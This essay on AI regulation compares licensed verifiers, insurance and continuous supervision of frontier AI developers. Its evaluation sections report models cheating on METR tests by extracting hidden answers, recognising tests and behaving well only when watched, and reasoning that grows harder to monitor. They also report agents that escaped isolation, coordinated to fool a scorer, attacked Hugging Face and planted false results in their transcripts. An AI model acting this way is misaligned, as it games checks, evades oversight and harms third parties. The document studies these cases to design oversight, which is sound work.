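The lobbying argument is strongest against an agency that regulates every effect of AI. The under secretary in the FRONTIER Act would deal only with catastrophic risk, so a teachers' union or a law firm would have little reason to lobby. Ball's point about trust also has a weakness, because if a company will share a problem only with someone who cannot act on it, the information helps other developers but does little to deter the company from being careless.

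Ball anticipates that developers might all choose the most lenient private body. In his plan, the commission could revoke that body's licence for serious negligence, and every developer it had certified would lose its protection from lawsuits. A careful developer would therefore avoid a lax body, because an accident by another of the body's customers could end its own protection.

The threat to revoke an inspection body's licence may not be credible if there are only two or three such bodies. Revoking one licence could remove protection from half the industry at once, including companies that had done nothing wrong. American prosecutors faced a similar difficulty with accounting firms. Their indictment of Arthur Andersen in 2002 destroyed the firm and left only four large auditors. Three years later, they settled with one of the four, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters instead of taking it to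 trial.

### Payment and the power to switch

The Institute for Law & AI objects that under most plans for licensed verifiers, developers would choose and pay the organisations that certify them. A verifier with high standards could lose business to a more accommodating competitor. To address a related problem, the financial ties of staff who come from AI companies, Ball suggests making them sell their shares and limiting how many of them a private body may employ. Neither measure removes a verifier's incentive to keep its customers.

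In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy raise the same concern about a body modelled on FINRA. Public members outnumber industry members on FINRA's board, but critics worry that some public members develop conflicts of interest over time. Under the proposal by Nguyen and colleagues, no industry money would fund the writing of standards. Developers would pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of public-interest work, such as the research organisation RAND, would do the evaluations. Developers would commit money and access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

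Industry funding seems to do the most damage when companies can choose who oversees them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates, but a nuclear plant can't switch to a different regulator, whereas American banks once could. By that measure, the body Hassabis proposes would be safer than competing verifiers, even though developers would fund both, but industry influence over its board would still be a problem.

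### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on this question comes from Gujarat, a state in western India that required industrial plants with a high potential to pollute to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant chose and paid a private auditor, who measured its emissions and reported to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year trial that Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan conducted with that regulator. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system and left the rest under the old one.

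In the new system, the researchers assigned auditors at random instead of letting plants choose their own. A central pool paid all auditors the same fee, which was high enough to cover a proper audit. Independent engineers then visited a random sample of the plants and repeated some of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke. The engineers' measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings fell just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked in both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully in the new one, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest people.

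The plants also cut their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties, accounted for most of the reduction. Accurate reports thus reduced pollution where the regulator was able and willing to punish it. The regulator later adopted random assignment.

The trial changed several things at once, so it can't show how much random assignment would achieve without the central pool or the repeat measurements. It does show that the familiar arrangement of a company hiring its own inspector can fail almost completely, even when the inspector only has to read a number from an instrument.

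### Credit ratings

A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors used to pay for these ratings, but in 1970 the rating agency Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead, and Standard & Poor's did the same in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie compared the two agencies' ratings in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). While only Moody's charged issuers, Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings on average to the same bonds. After Standard & Poor's began charging issuers too, its ratings rose to match those of Moody's, and they rose most where it could expect larger fees.

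The worst failure came with securities built from bundles of home loans. The official American inquiry into the financial crisis found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded. The agencies' models had underestimated how far house prices could fall across the whole country. The agencies also had a conflict of interest, because a few investment banks supplied most of this business and could take it to another agency. Ratings of ordinary corporate bonds held up better. Thousands of companies issue those, so an agency loses little business if it offends one of them.

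Becker and Milbourn found in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) that as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share, the two older agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting default. This seriously weakens the argument that competition would keep AI verifiers honest. Competition rewards verifiers for giving paying customers what they want, and Ball's safe harbour gives a developer a reason to want the certificate whether or not the audit was thorough.

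In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign credit rating agencies to certain new securities, much as the researchers assigned auditors in Gujarat. The final law instead required a study and left the decision to the SEC, which never introduced such a system.

### What carries over to AI

A verifier under the FRONTIER Act might have only five or six possible customers, and losing one could cost it a fifth of its income. That would put it in much the same position as an agency rating mortgage securities. The scarcity of qualified inspectors gives verifiers some protection, because a developer that dismissed a good one might struggle to find another. But the scarcity also makes the government reluctant to revoke a licence. Under the bill, developers would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the under secretary had licensed one with room for a new customer.

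Random assignment could work with as few as three verifiers, as long as none has a conflict of interest with the developer it is assigned to. Changing verifiers often would have the same drawbacks as rotating a regulator's own staff. A regulator could instead assign a verifier for several years, pay it from a levy on all developers, and forbid the developer to dismiss it. The FRONTIER Act leaves most conflict-of-interest rules to the under secretary but requires each developer to retain its own verifier, so Congress would probably have to amend the bill to let a regulator assign them.

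Repeat checks are harder to transfer to AI. An engineer in Gujarat could measure the same chimney again and expect a similar reading. Two honest AI verifiers could disagree about whether a model's benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe, because the answer depends on guesses about rare events. A verifier that wanted to please its customer could choose a generous assumption and defend it in good faith, without falsifying anything.

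Nguyen and colleagues say that there is no settled science of frontier assessment and that models change between tests. They would certify a company's processes and monitor them continuously, and they want early evaluations to carry an explicit warning that confidence in them is provisional.

A second team can still repeat some of a verifier's work, checking whether the tests took place as described, whether it gets similar scores, and whether the report left out an awkward result. The FRONTIER Act would let the under secretary order a new assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings, much like the repeat measurements in Gujarat. A regulator could also test the verifiers by giving them a model with a known flaw. In a 2025 exercise, Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's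 weights or training data, failed.

The bill would punish a careless verifier mainly by taking away its licence. Victims of a catastrophe could sue it only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, and they would need clear and convincing evidence. If a model it had assessed proved unsafe, the verifier could keep its licence if it had already reported the problem, recommended an adequate remedy, and been ignored. That would give it a good reason to put its concerns in writing, and perhaps to list more than a developer can usefully act on.

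People who want better AI audits have financial ties of their own. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, set up a nonprofit in 2026 to promote independent audits. Its funders include the AI Underwriting Company and Fathom, the group that turned Ball's plan into model legislation, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). The nonprofit has also taken donations from current and former employees of frontier developers. Brundage expects insurers and large business customers to push AI companies to hire auditors.

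### Whether insurers can price a catastrophe

An insurer has fewer claims to pay when its customers have fewer accidents, so it may spend money to prevent them. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of fire insurance. A homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant also protects the neighbours, but gets nothing for protecting them. An insurer that covers the whole street saves money whenever a fire doesn't spread. Similarly, an insurer covering several AI developers would have a reason to pay for safety research that no single developer would fund.

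An insurer has to know how dangerous each customer is. Otherwise the riskiest companies have the most reason to buy cover (adverse selection), and a company with cover may take less care (moral hazard). The think tank CSIS says in *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* that insurers cannot see which models their business customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, and insurers still had no good way to verify customers' security. A law that required developers to buy insurance could also require them to give the insurer access to their systems, but insurers would still need people who could understand what they found.

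Insurers would learn little from experience about the rarest accidents. If five developers each have a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe in any year, the chance that ten years pass without one is 95%. If the true risk were ten times higher, the chance would still be 61%. After a decade without a catastrophe, an insurer would therefore have very little evidence about which figure is right, and the correct premium could differ by a factor of ten.

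The cost of capital is another difficulty, because an insurer that promises to pay $100 billion must be able to find that money, even if it will probably never need it. In the illustration below, the insurer reserves the full amount of each possible loss, and its investors want an extra return of 5% a year for tying up their money.

| Possible loss | Chance per year | Average loss per year | Return to investors | Total premium | Saving if the developer halves the risk |
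|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 20 | $50 million | $50 million | $100 million | $25 million (25%) |
| $100 billion | 1 in 1,000 | $100 million | $5 billion | $5.1 billion | $50 million (1%) |

For the smaller loss, a developer that halves its risk saves a quarter of its premium. For the larger one, it saves only 1%, because the insurer still has to keep the same amount in reserve. A real insurer could lower this cost by spreading its capital over unrelated risks such as hurricanes and earthquakes. But one AI accident might harm thousands of its customers at once, which would make their risks related. Since the price alone gives developers so little incentive to prevent catastrophes, an insurer would have to rely on conditions of cover, such as a test the developer must pass.

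A company with its own money at stake is not always careful. Before 2008, the insurance group AIG sold protection against losses on many of the same mortgage securities that the rating agencies had misjudged. It collected fees for years, kept too little in reserve and needed a government rescue of more than $180 billion. AIG sold this protection through a unit outside ordinary insurance regulation, so an insurance mandate for AI would need supervisors who make insurers hold enough capital.

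Insurers may also refuse to sell coverage. Ball describes how uncertainty about liability in the 1980s left vaccine makers, day-care providers and towns unable to afford insurance or, in some cases, to get it at all. If no insurer would cover a frontier developer, requiring insurance would amount to a ban unless the government provided the coverage.

The American nuclear industry combines private and collective insurance. Each plant site buys about $500 million of private cover. If an accident costs more, every reactor operator has to contribute to a pool of roughly $16 billion, and Congress decides what to do about any loss beyond that. The shared pool gives operators a direct reason to care about each other's safety. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, they set up an institute to inspect one another's plants.

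If five AI developers each pledged $3 billion, they could create a pool of nearly the same size. They might then press a careless rival to improve, though they could also use inspections to learn its secrets or slow it down. Any losses beyond the pool would still fall on victims or taxpayers, so the government would need the power to stop a model even if insurers were willing to cover it.

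## What a regulator must be able to check in a frontier AI system

Anyone who inspects a frontier developer, whether a public agency, a licensed verifier or an insurer, has to find out what the company's models can do and how well the company controls them. This takes several kinds of expertise, and someone who is good at one may be little help with another. For example, a specialist in network attacks can test whether a model is able to break into a computer, but may not know how to judge a developer's claim that its staff would notice if the model did.

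Checking a frontier AI system involves six tasks. One is judging a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Several of the tasks require reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers.

| Task | Skill | Access needed | Mistake an unskilled reviewer might make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring dangerous capabilities | Designing hard tests and getting a model's best performance | A version without refusals, reasoning traces, a large computing budget | Treating a low score as the limit of what the model can do |
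| Testing safeguards | Attacking them as a persistent criminal would | The public interface, and records of what each filter blocked | Calling a model safe because it refused some obvious requests |
| Judging a safety case | Finding the claim on which the whole argument depends | The full argument, the data behind it, and staff to question | Checking only that each claim has some evidence beside it |
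| Examining internal use before release | Tracing what a model can reach and do inside the company | Logs and reasoning traces from internal use | Reviewing only the version that customers will get |
| Checking security | Attacking computer systems and tracing who can reach what | The systems that store and run the weights, and their logs | Accepting a written policy as proof |
| Investigating incidents | Reconstructing events from incomplete or altered records | Original logs, full transcripts, the model itself, and staff | Relying on the records that the company selected |

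An evaluator can use the public interface to see how a model treats ordinary customers. This is a poor way to learn what the model could do for a criminal who got past its safeguards, because the model may refuse the test tasks. A developer can instead supply a version that does not refuse. OpenAI did so for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests how well AI systems carry out long tasks on their own.

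Without a version of the model that doesn't refuse, testers have to decide how to score refusals. Suppose a model completes 40 of 100 dangerous tasks, fails 10 and refuses the other 50. It scores 40% if refusals count as failures and 90% if they count as successes. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) explains that OpenAI counted refusals as successes when it tested GPT-6 Astra. This is the cautious choice, since it may overstate what the model can do but won't miss an ability hidden behind a refusal. Martino Lena points out that nothing in OpenAI's published account distinguishes this choice from a purely technical one.

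Access to a model's weights gives an evaluator the most freedom. A skilled team can use them to retrain the model to bring out abilities it does not normally show, or to look for signs of hidden behaviour in its internal calculations. Weights are also the most attractive target for theft, so developers have good reason to be careful with them. The EU's rules of July 2026 let the Commission request every kind of access in the table, but that right is of little use without staff who can work with what the Commission receives.

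### One model, three measurements

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model is predicted to complete half the time. A task's length is METR's estimate of how long it takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR runs the model on the tasks and fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from a task's length.

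When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
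| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours | None given; far beyond what the tests can measure |

The way an evaluator scores cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks that take a person about a day. It succeeds honestly in four, cheats in three and fails in three. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the evaluator discards the attempts that involved cheating, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate is 50%, so only the 40% figure puts it below a day. The other two put it among longer tasks, where evaluators have little evidence. METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks to 228 in January, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more. Discarding attempts at a few of those 31 removes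 much of METR's evidence on long tasks.

Which of the three methods is right depends on the purpose. A company that wants to use the model for programming mostly cares how often it does the job as instructed, so the 11-hour figure is the most relevant. But a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it without cheating, in which case 11 hours understates its ability. A regulator worried about models getting round restrictions may care more about the frequent cheating than about any of the three numbers.

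The choice of method also affects how the model compares with others. With a time horizon of 11.3 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. If a law imposed extra duties on any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, OpenAI would face them under two of the three methods. Such a law would have to specify the method or say who chooses it.

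METR did not treat any of the figures as a robust measurement. It still used the long-term trend in AI capabilities and other test scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research. That judgement seems reasonable, though some of the evidence came from the company under test.

METR also conducted the evaluation under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. METR says this review did not change any of its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions based on confidential information. It warns the public not to rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

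### Three successes in ten, then six

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that a model must take over in 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of the same model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts the following month. These results do not show that the model had become twice as good at attacking networks.

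Ten attempts per version are too few to establish that the two versions' success rates differ. The 95% interval for the true success rate runs from about 7% to 65% with 3 successes in 10, and from about 26% to 88% with 6. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, two sets of ten attempts would still differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time.

AISI would need about 42 attempts with each version to have an 80% chance of confirming a real rise in success rate from 30% to 60%. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), so the full comparison could take 8.4 billion tokens. An evaluator with a small computing budget may have to settle for an uncertain answer.

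The newer version was probably better, because it completed AISI's second simulated network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier version could not complete it. Counting completed steps is also more informative than counting complete takeovers, which treats a failure at step 31 the same as a failure at step 2. The earlier version averaged 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, and the next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

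For some decisions the difference between 3 and 6 hardly matters, because an attacker who fails can often try again. If each attempt has an independent 30% chance of success, five attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success. If each has a 60% chance, that rises to 99%. Either figure would justify precautions if real networks were as easy to attack as AISI's.

AISI's simulated networks have no defenders and do not penalize a model for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended company.

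Other features of the tests understate what models can do. In a separate set of shorter cybersecurity tasks, AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens to compare new models with old ones. Even with that limit, Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks every time. The tasks are therefore now too easy to show how much better the next model is.

The two versions of Mythos Preview also had the same name. AISI notes that a later version of a model can be noticeably more capable, so a reviewer needs to know which version a developer tested and whether customers now use a different one.

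### Four depths of checking

A reviewer who only reads the report learns that the time horizon is 11.3 hours and can confirm that the developer ran the tests the law requires. Questioning the result means asking how the evaluator treated cheating, how many attempts there were, and which version of the model was tested. This requires someone who has run similar tests before, but hardly any computing power.

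Repeating the tests can reveal mistakes and missing results, but it requires access to the same model and enough computing power to run it. However, a second team that used the same tasks as METR would give the model the same opportunities to cheat. Only a team that can design new tests can close those loopholes or find a danger the developer never thought of. AISI does this kind of work when it builds simulated networks with active defences.

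The European Commission's AI Office began by asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information on security, external evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models, because it considered the documents they had voluntarily disclosed about the summer's incidents insufficient. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays this from Euronews. A regulator can expose a weak argument with little effort by asking good questions, but questions cannot establish whether the answers are true.

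A regulator needs to be able to design new tests for some models, because a developer has less reason to be frank in its reports if it knows the regulator can only read them.

Many governments would struggle to do more than ask questions. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026) led a study of 24 countries for the World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* found that most of the countries had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and verification. At most seven had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The study used only public information, so it may have missed capacity that governments keep secret.

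### Models that recognise tests

All four depths of checking become less reliable if a model can detect that it is being tested. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR saw the model reason extensively about the test environment. An unsafe model can pass a test if it behaves well whenever it detects one. Tests also cannot measure abilities that the model does not use during them.

Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 20% chance that a model would act against its users if given the opportunity. Her test catches 90% of such models and never flags a safe one. If the model passes, her estimate should fall to about 2%. But if unsafe models recognise the test 80% of the time and behave well whenever they do, the test catches only 18% of them, and a pass lowers her estimate only from 20% to about 17%.

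METR found some of GPT-5.6 Sol's faults reassuring. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly overtly, and OpenAI detected such incidents and told METR about them, which METR took as a sign that OpenAI would probably notice worse tendencies too. METR says it might become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because they could have learned to avoid detection. A reviewer who only counted faults would see that decline as an improvement.

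Evaluators can check a model's reasoning traces for signs that it recognizes a test. METR credits OpenAI with not training its models on these traces, since doing so would pressure a model to hide its intentions. But this evidence may be getting weaker. Martino Lena reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor and the monitoring was less reliable.

OpenAI released Astra anyway and treated the model's underlying alignment as the main safeguard. A skilled reviewer of a safety case would ask how OpenAI knows the model is well aligned when one of the main ways of checking has become less reliable. A reviewer without that skill might only note that the company had written about both monitoring and alignment.

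Evidence from ordinary use can help, because a model doing real work has no test to recognise. A regulator needs the company's internal logs to get this evidence. METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 documented 44 incidents in which developers' agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had given METR access to their most capable internal models and a good deal of unpublished information.

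### Models that customers never see

A regulator that reviewed only the product on sale would have missed most of what went wrong at OpenAI in July 2026. METR estimates that about 95% of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers can use, but OpenAI had switched off its cybersecurity filters for the test. METR thinks those filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions.

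Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the EU AI Act may cover some models that a company never releases. If courts disagree, the AI Office could thoroughly examine a model's public version and still have no right to see the more dangerous one that the company uses internally.

A reviewer also cannot judge the security of internal use from documents. The Indian Express article *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that, besides attacking Hugging Face, the agents gained access to a cluster of OpenAI's own computers and obtained credentials that exposed some internal data to the public internet. A written security policy would not reveal such a weakness, so someone has to examine or attack the systems.

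A regulator that tests models on its own computers takes on some of the developers' risks. Developers can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), so a regulator needs people who can contain a model as well as people who can test it. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every frontier developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable espionage targets.

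### The dispute over access to Mythos

AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview before its limited release. In May 2026, while the European Commission was still negotiating, a journalist asked its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, whether the Commission had requested access to the model. The Decoder reported that he avoided the question. OpenAI, by contrast, had offered the Commission access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber model without being pressed.

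Later in May, Commission officials travelled to San Francisco to meet Anthropic. They also wanted European companies to have access to the model, according to TechRadar's *EU to talk with Anthropic over access to Mythos AI Model*, which cites Bloomberg. Anthropic reportedly wanted to give it to other organisations, but the White House had rejected a plan to add several dozen more, citing security concerns.

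At the end of May, Anthropic proposed giving ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its model. On 1 June the Commission confirmed only that it had held productive meetings with Anthropic about possible access. CNA's *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access* named ENISA as the likely recipient once the Commission and Anthropic had agreed. The two sides then spent months negotiating the type and extent of access. White House restrictions on foreign access complicated the talks.

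Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that ENISA was testing a later model, Mythos 5, by 10 September. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which it did not give to ENISA. AISI did not get that version either, according to a person familiar with the matter.

AISI's exclusion from Mythos 5.1 shows that access can easily end when it depends on a developer's agreement. A few days after the news about ENISA, Amodei promised to let embedded evaluators into Anthropic. Martino Lena accepts that both decisions may have been made in good faith, but argues that regulators should not have to depend on good faith.

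The Commission's position was stronger in September than in May because its enforcement powers had taken effect in August. Yet Regnier still credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic for ENISA's access, and did not mention a legal demand. The AI Act gives the Commission power over companies that sell in Europe, but not over the US government. If the Commission legally demanded access while the US restricted foreign access, Anthropic could be unable to obey both.

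### Investigating the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on difficult cybersecurity problems, some of which were probably impossible to solve as intended. It launched tens of thousands of agents at once, which were supposed to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages through an internal system, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

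The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how an automated scorer worked so they could fool it into accepting their answers. The agents had read a published paper about the test and believed the scorer would check their transcripts for cheating. OpenAI's version of the test had no such scorer, so the agents were acting partly on a false belief.

OpenAI did not realise what its agents had done until a week after the attack ended. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to evidence that its own agents were responsible. It said so publicly on 21 July, as Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

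Hugging Face published its own technical analysis of the incident on 29 July. On 26 August, OpenAI published a report on the whole incident, and researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research published a more detailed study of part of it.

The outside researchers could investigate only what OpenAI had agreed to. METR (2026) lists seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked it to add, about which models took part, what the agents did and why, and whether they tried to conceal it. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, how the behaviour had arisen in training, and whether OpenAI's planned remedies would work. It also excluded everything after 13 July, although agents later compromised more of OpenAI's own systems. Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, told The New York Times that this later activity was probably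 more important for judging how serious the incident was.

OpenAI first invited the researchers for two days, then let them return twice, for six days in total. At first they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They later received a much larger set, selected by a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. Ajeya Cotra of METR said their view of the incident "changed in big ways" over the six days. They did not understand the complex way the agents had organised themselves until the last day. If OpenAI had not invited them back, they would have published a less accurate account without knowing it.

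The researchers tested whether the larger set was complete by choosing 100 messages at random and trying to find the agent that had written each one. From this they estimated that their transcripts included the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the message board during the main period. A regulator could use the same method on any records a company hands over, and would need little more than a random sample and enough time.

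Some of the records were unreliable or missing. At least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts contained false results that agents had inserted while testing ways to deceive the scorer. These were small and easy to spot, but METR could not rule out having missed more sophisticated ones. OpenAI had also replaced one internal system on 6 July, before the attack, and said that this erased the earlier messages stored there.

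Three people could not read all the material, so they analysed it with GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of computing services that OpenAI provided free. This meant relying on one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The model made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and it often accepted the agents' own accounts of their behaviour. METR saw no sign that the model had lied, but was not confident that it would have noticed a lie. A regulator could reduce this problem by using a model from a different developer, if the company being inspected allowed its records to be taken off its premises.

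The researchers could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had restricted access to it after the incident. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and analyse training data. Both would help to explain why a model misbehaved, which was one of the questions that OpenAI's terms excluded.

OpenAI said its cooperation set "an important precedent for the industry", and METR praised the company for sharing the raw reasoning traces. A company that voluntarily admits outsiders after an embarrassing failure deserves some credit. But Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, points out that nuclear and aviation companies also have trade secrets and still give inspectors access. A regulator could ask its own questions, choose which records to examine, and keep investigating after the company wanted to stop.

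### When nobody knows how to measure the danger

Nguyen and colleagues observe that frontier assessment has no settled science, which is a serious objection to safety rules that depend on test scores. If competent evaluators can put the same model's time horizon at 11 hours or 270 hours, a developer could reasonably challenge a penalty based on either figure. Testing every model more often would not help much if the tests are unreliable.

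One reply is that a regulator can judge how a company manages risk even when it cannot measure the risk precisely. OpenAI's response to problems before the Hugging Face attack is a good example. On 4 July, heavy activity by agents caused an outage in one of OpenAI's internal systems, and the company opened a security investigation the next day. It paused some evaluations while it dealt with the weakness it had found, then approved a restart on 7 July. The agents began the attack on Hugging Face four days later.

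A regulator could ask who approved the restart, what they knew about the agents' messages to each other, and what evidence would have made them wait. Answering these questions requires an experienced investigator but not an agreed way to measure a model's abilities. OpenAI concluded in hindsight that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

This approach has limits too, because a company can follow a bad plan perfectly. Martino Lena criticises the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can sign voluntarily to help show that they comply with the AI Act. The Code specifies the stages at which developers must disclose information but lets them decide what is relevant. She proposes that the AI Office publish its own list of the value judgements developers make, such as how to count refusals or when to stop testing. Developers would have to explain each choice, and the office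 could then compare companies and challenge unusual choices.

Judging a company's risk management still requires some testing, because a sensible procedure for responding to alarms is useless if the alarms don't go off. A regulator could test this by staging a harmless violation and timing the response. METR says ordinary tests before release cannot establish whether models have learned to evade a company's monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to the company's internal systems. A regulator that judges risk management may therefore need more access than one that only tests finished models.

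The law can also decide who bears the risk when the evidence is uncertain. If the evidence is compatible with both 11 and 270 hours, a regulator could require the precautions suited to the higher figure until better tests narrow the range. This would delay some harmless models but give developers a commercial reason to pay for better tests.

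## How much staff, money and authority a regulator needs

A regulator would have had to hear about OpenAI's decision to restart its tests in July 2026 that same week to question it. Supervision is meant to make this possible. It is continuing oversight of named companies, with rights to inside information and discretion about when to act. American regulators supervise banks and nuclear plants this way, and Wills argues in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that frontier AI developers should be supervised too.

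Wills proposes a law that would ban some activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless the developer submits to supervision. Supervisors could read the developer's internal documents, interview staff at every level, sit in on meetings and ask for more data, even if they didn't suspect a breach. They could choose whether to give informal advice, require a change of practice, delay a launch or, in an extreme case, revoke a licence.

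The argument for discretion is that nobody yet knows which rules frontier AI needs, and detailed rules can go out of date quickly. A supervisor can start by learning how each developer works and passing good practices from one to another. If a serious danger appears later, the supervisor will already have the knowledge and the power to act. Developers have a reason to cooperate, because supervisors can be more lenient with a company that is open with them.

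Wills accepts that discretion has drawbacks. Supervisors can make arbitrary decisions, defer too much to companies or obstruct useful products, and developers may not know in advance what will satisfy them. The supervisor's files would attract hackers, and its duties might expand until they distracted it from the worst risks. Wills thinks careful design can contain these problems. That is plausible if the regulator's leaders are protected from dismissal, but a government that can dismiss supervisors at will could use their discretion to favour one developer over another.

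### Approval, audit and supervision

The main alternatives are to approve each product once, before its launch, or to audit each company at fixed intervals. OpenAI's July incident gives an idea of what each method would reveal:

| | One-off approval | Yearly audit | Supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the regulator looks | Before a launch | Once a year | All year |
| What it would probably have seen in July | Very little, because most of the agents ran on a model that OpenAI did not plan to release | Records of the attack, months later | The outage on 4 July and the restart on 7 July, if OpenAI reported them promptly |
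| Main weakness | The developer can change the product or its use afterwards | The company can prepare for the visit | It costs more, and supervisors may grow close to the company |

Suppose an auditor visits OpenAI for two weeks each year, on dates picked at random. The chance that the visit would overlap with the week between the outage and the attack on Hugging Face is about 6%.

Bank supervision is continuous because a bank's position can deteriorate within days. Large American banks send the Federal Reserve daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports. Supervisors also meet managers regularly and sometimes examine one subject in depth. They mostly check how well the bank manages its risks, which remain the bank's responsibility. An AI supervisor could work similarly. It might receive a weekly list of security alerts and new internal models, and occasionally try to repeat a surprising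 test result.

The Federal Reserve also assigns staff to particular companies. In 2014 it had a team of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest US bank groups. A team that follows one company for years learns what is normal there and whom to ask when something changes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further and stations inspectors at power plants, where they can watch the equipment. British financial regulators mostly work from their own offices. An AI supervisor could probably work from its own offices too, except when examining a model's weights, which are safer on the developer's computers.

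Even close supervision can fail. Silicon Valley Bank roughly tripled in size in two years and then failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve's own review found that supervisors had not fully recognised the bank's weaknesses as it grew, and had not done enough to make it fix the ones they did find. The bank had 31 open supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. More staff might have found the weaknesses sooner, but supervisors would still have had to decide to make the bank fix them.

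In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten almost through the steel lid of the reactor vessel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspectors at the plant had missed the damage. Its staff had drafted an order to shut the plant for an inspection by the end of 2001, but the commission let the plant run until February 2002.

### A staffing estimate

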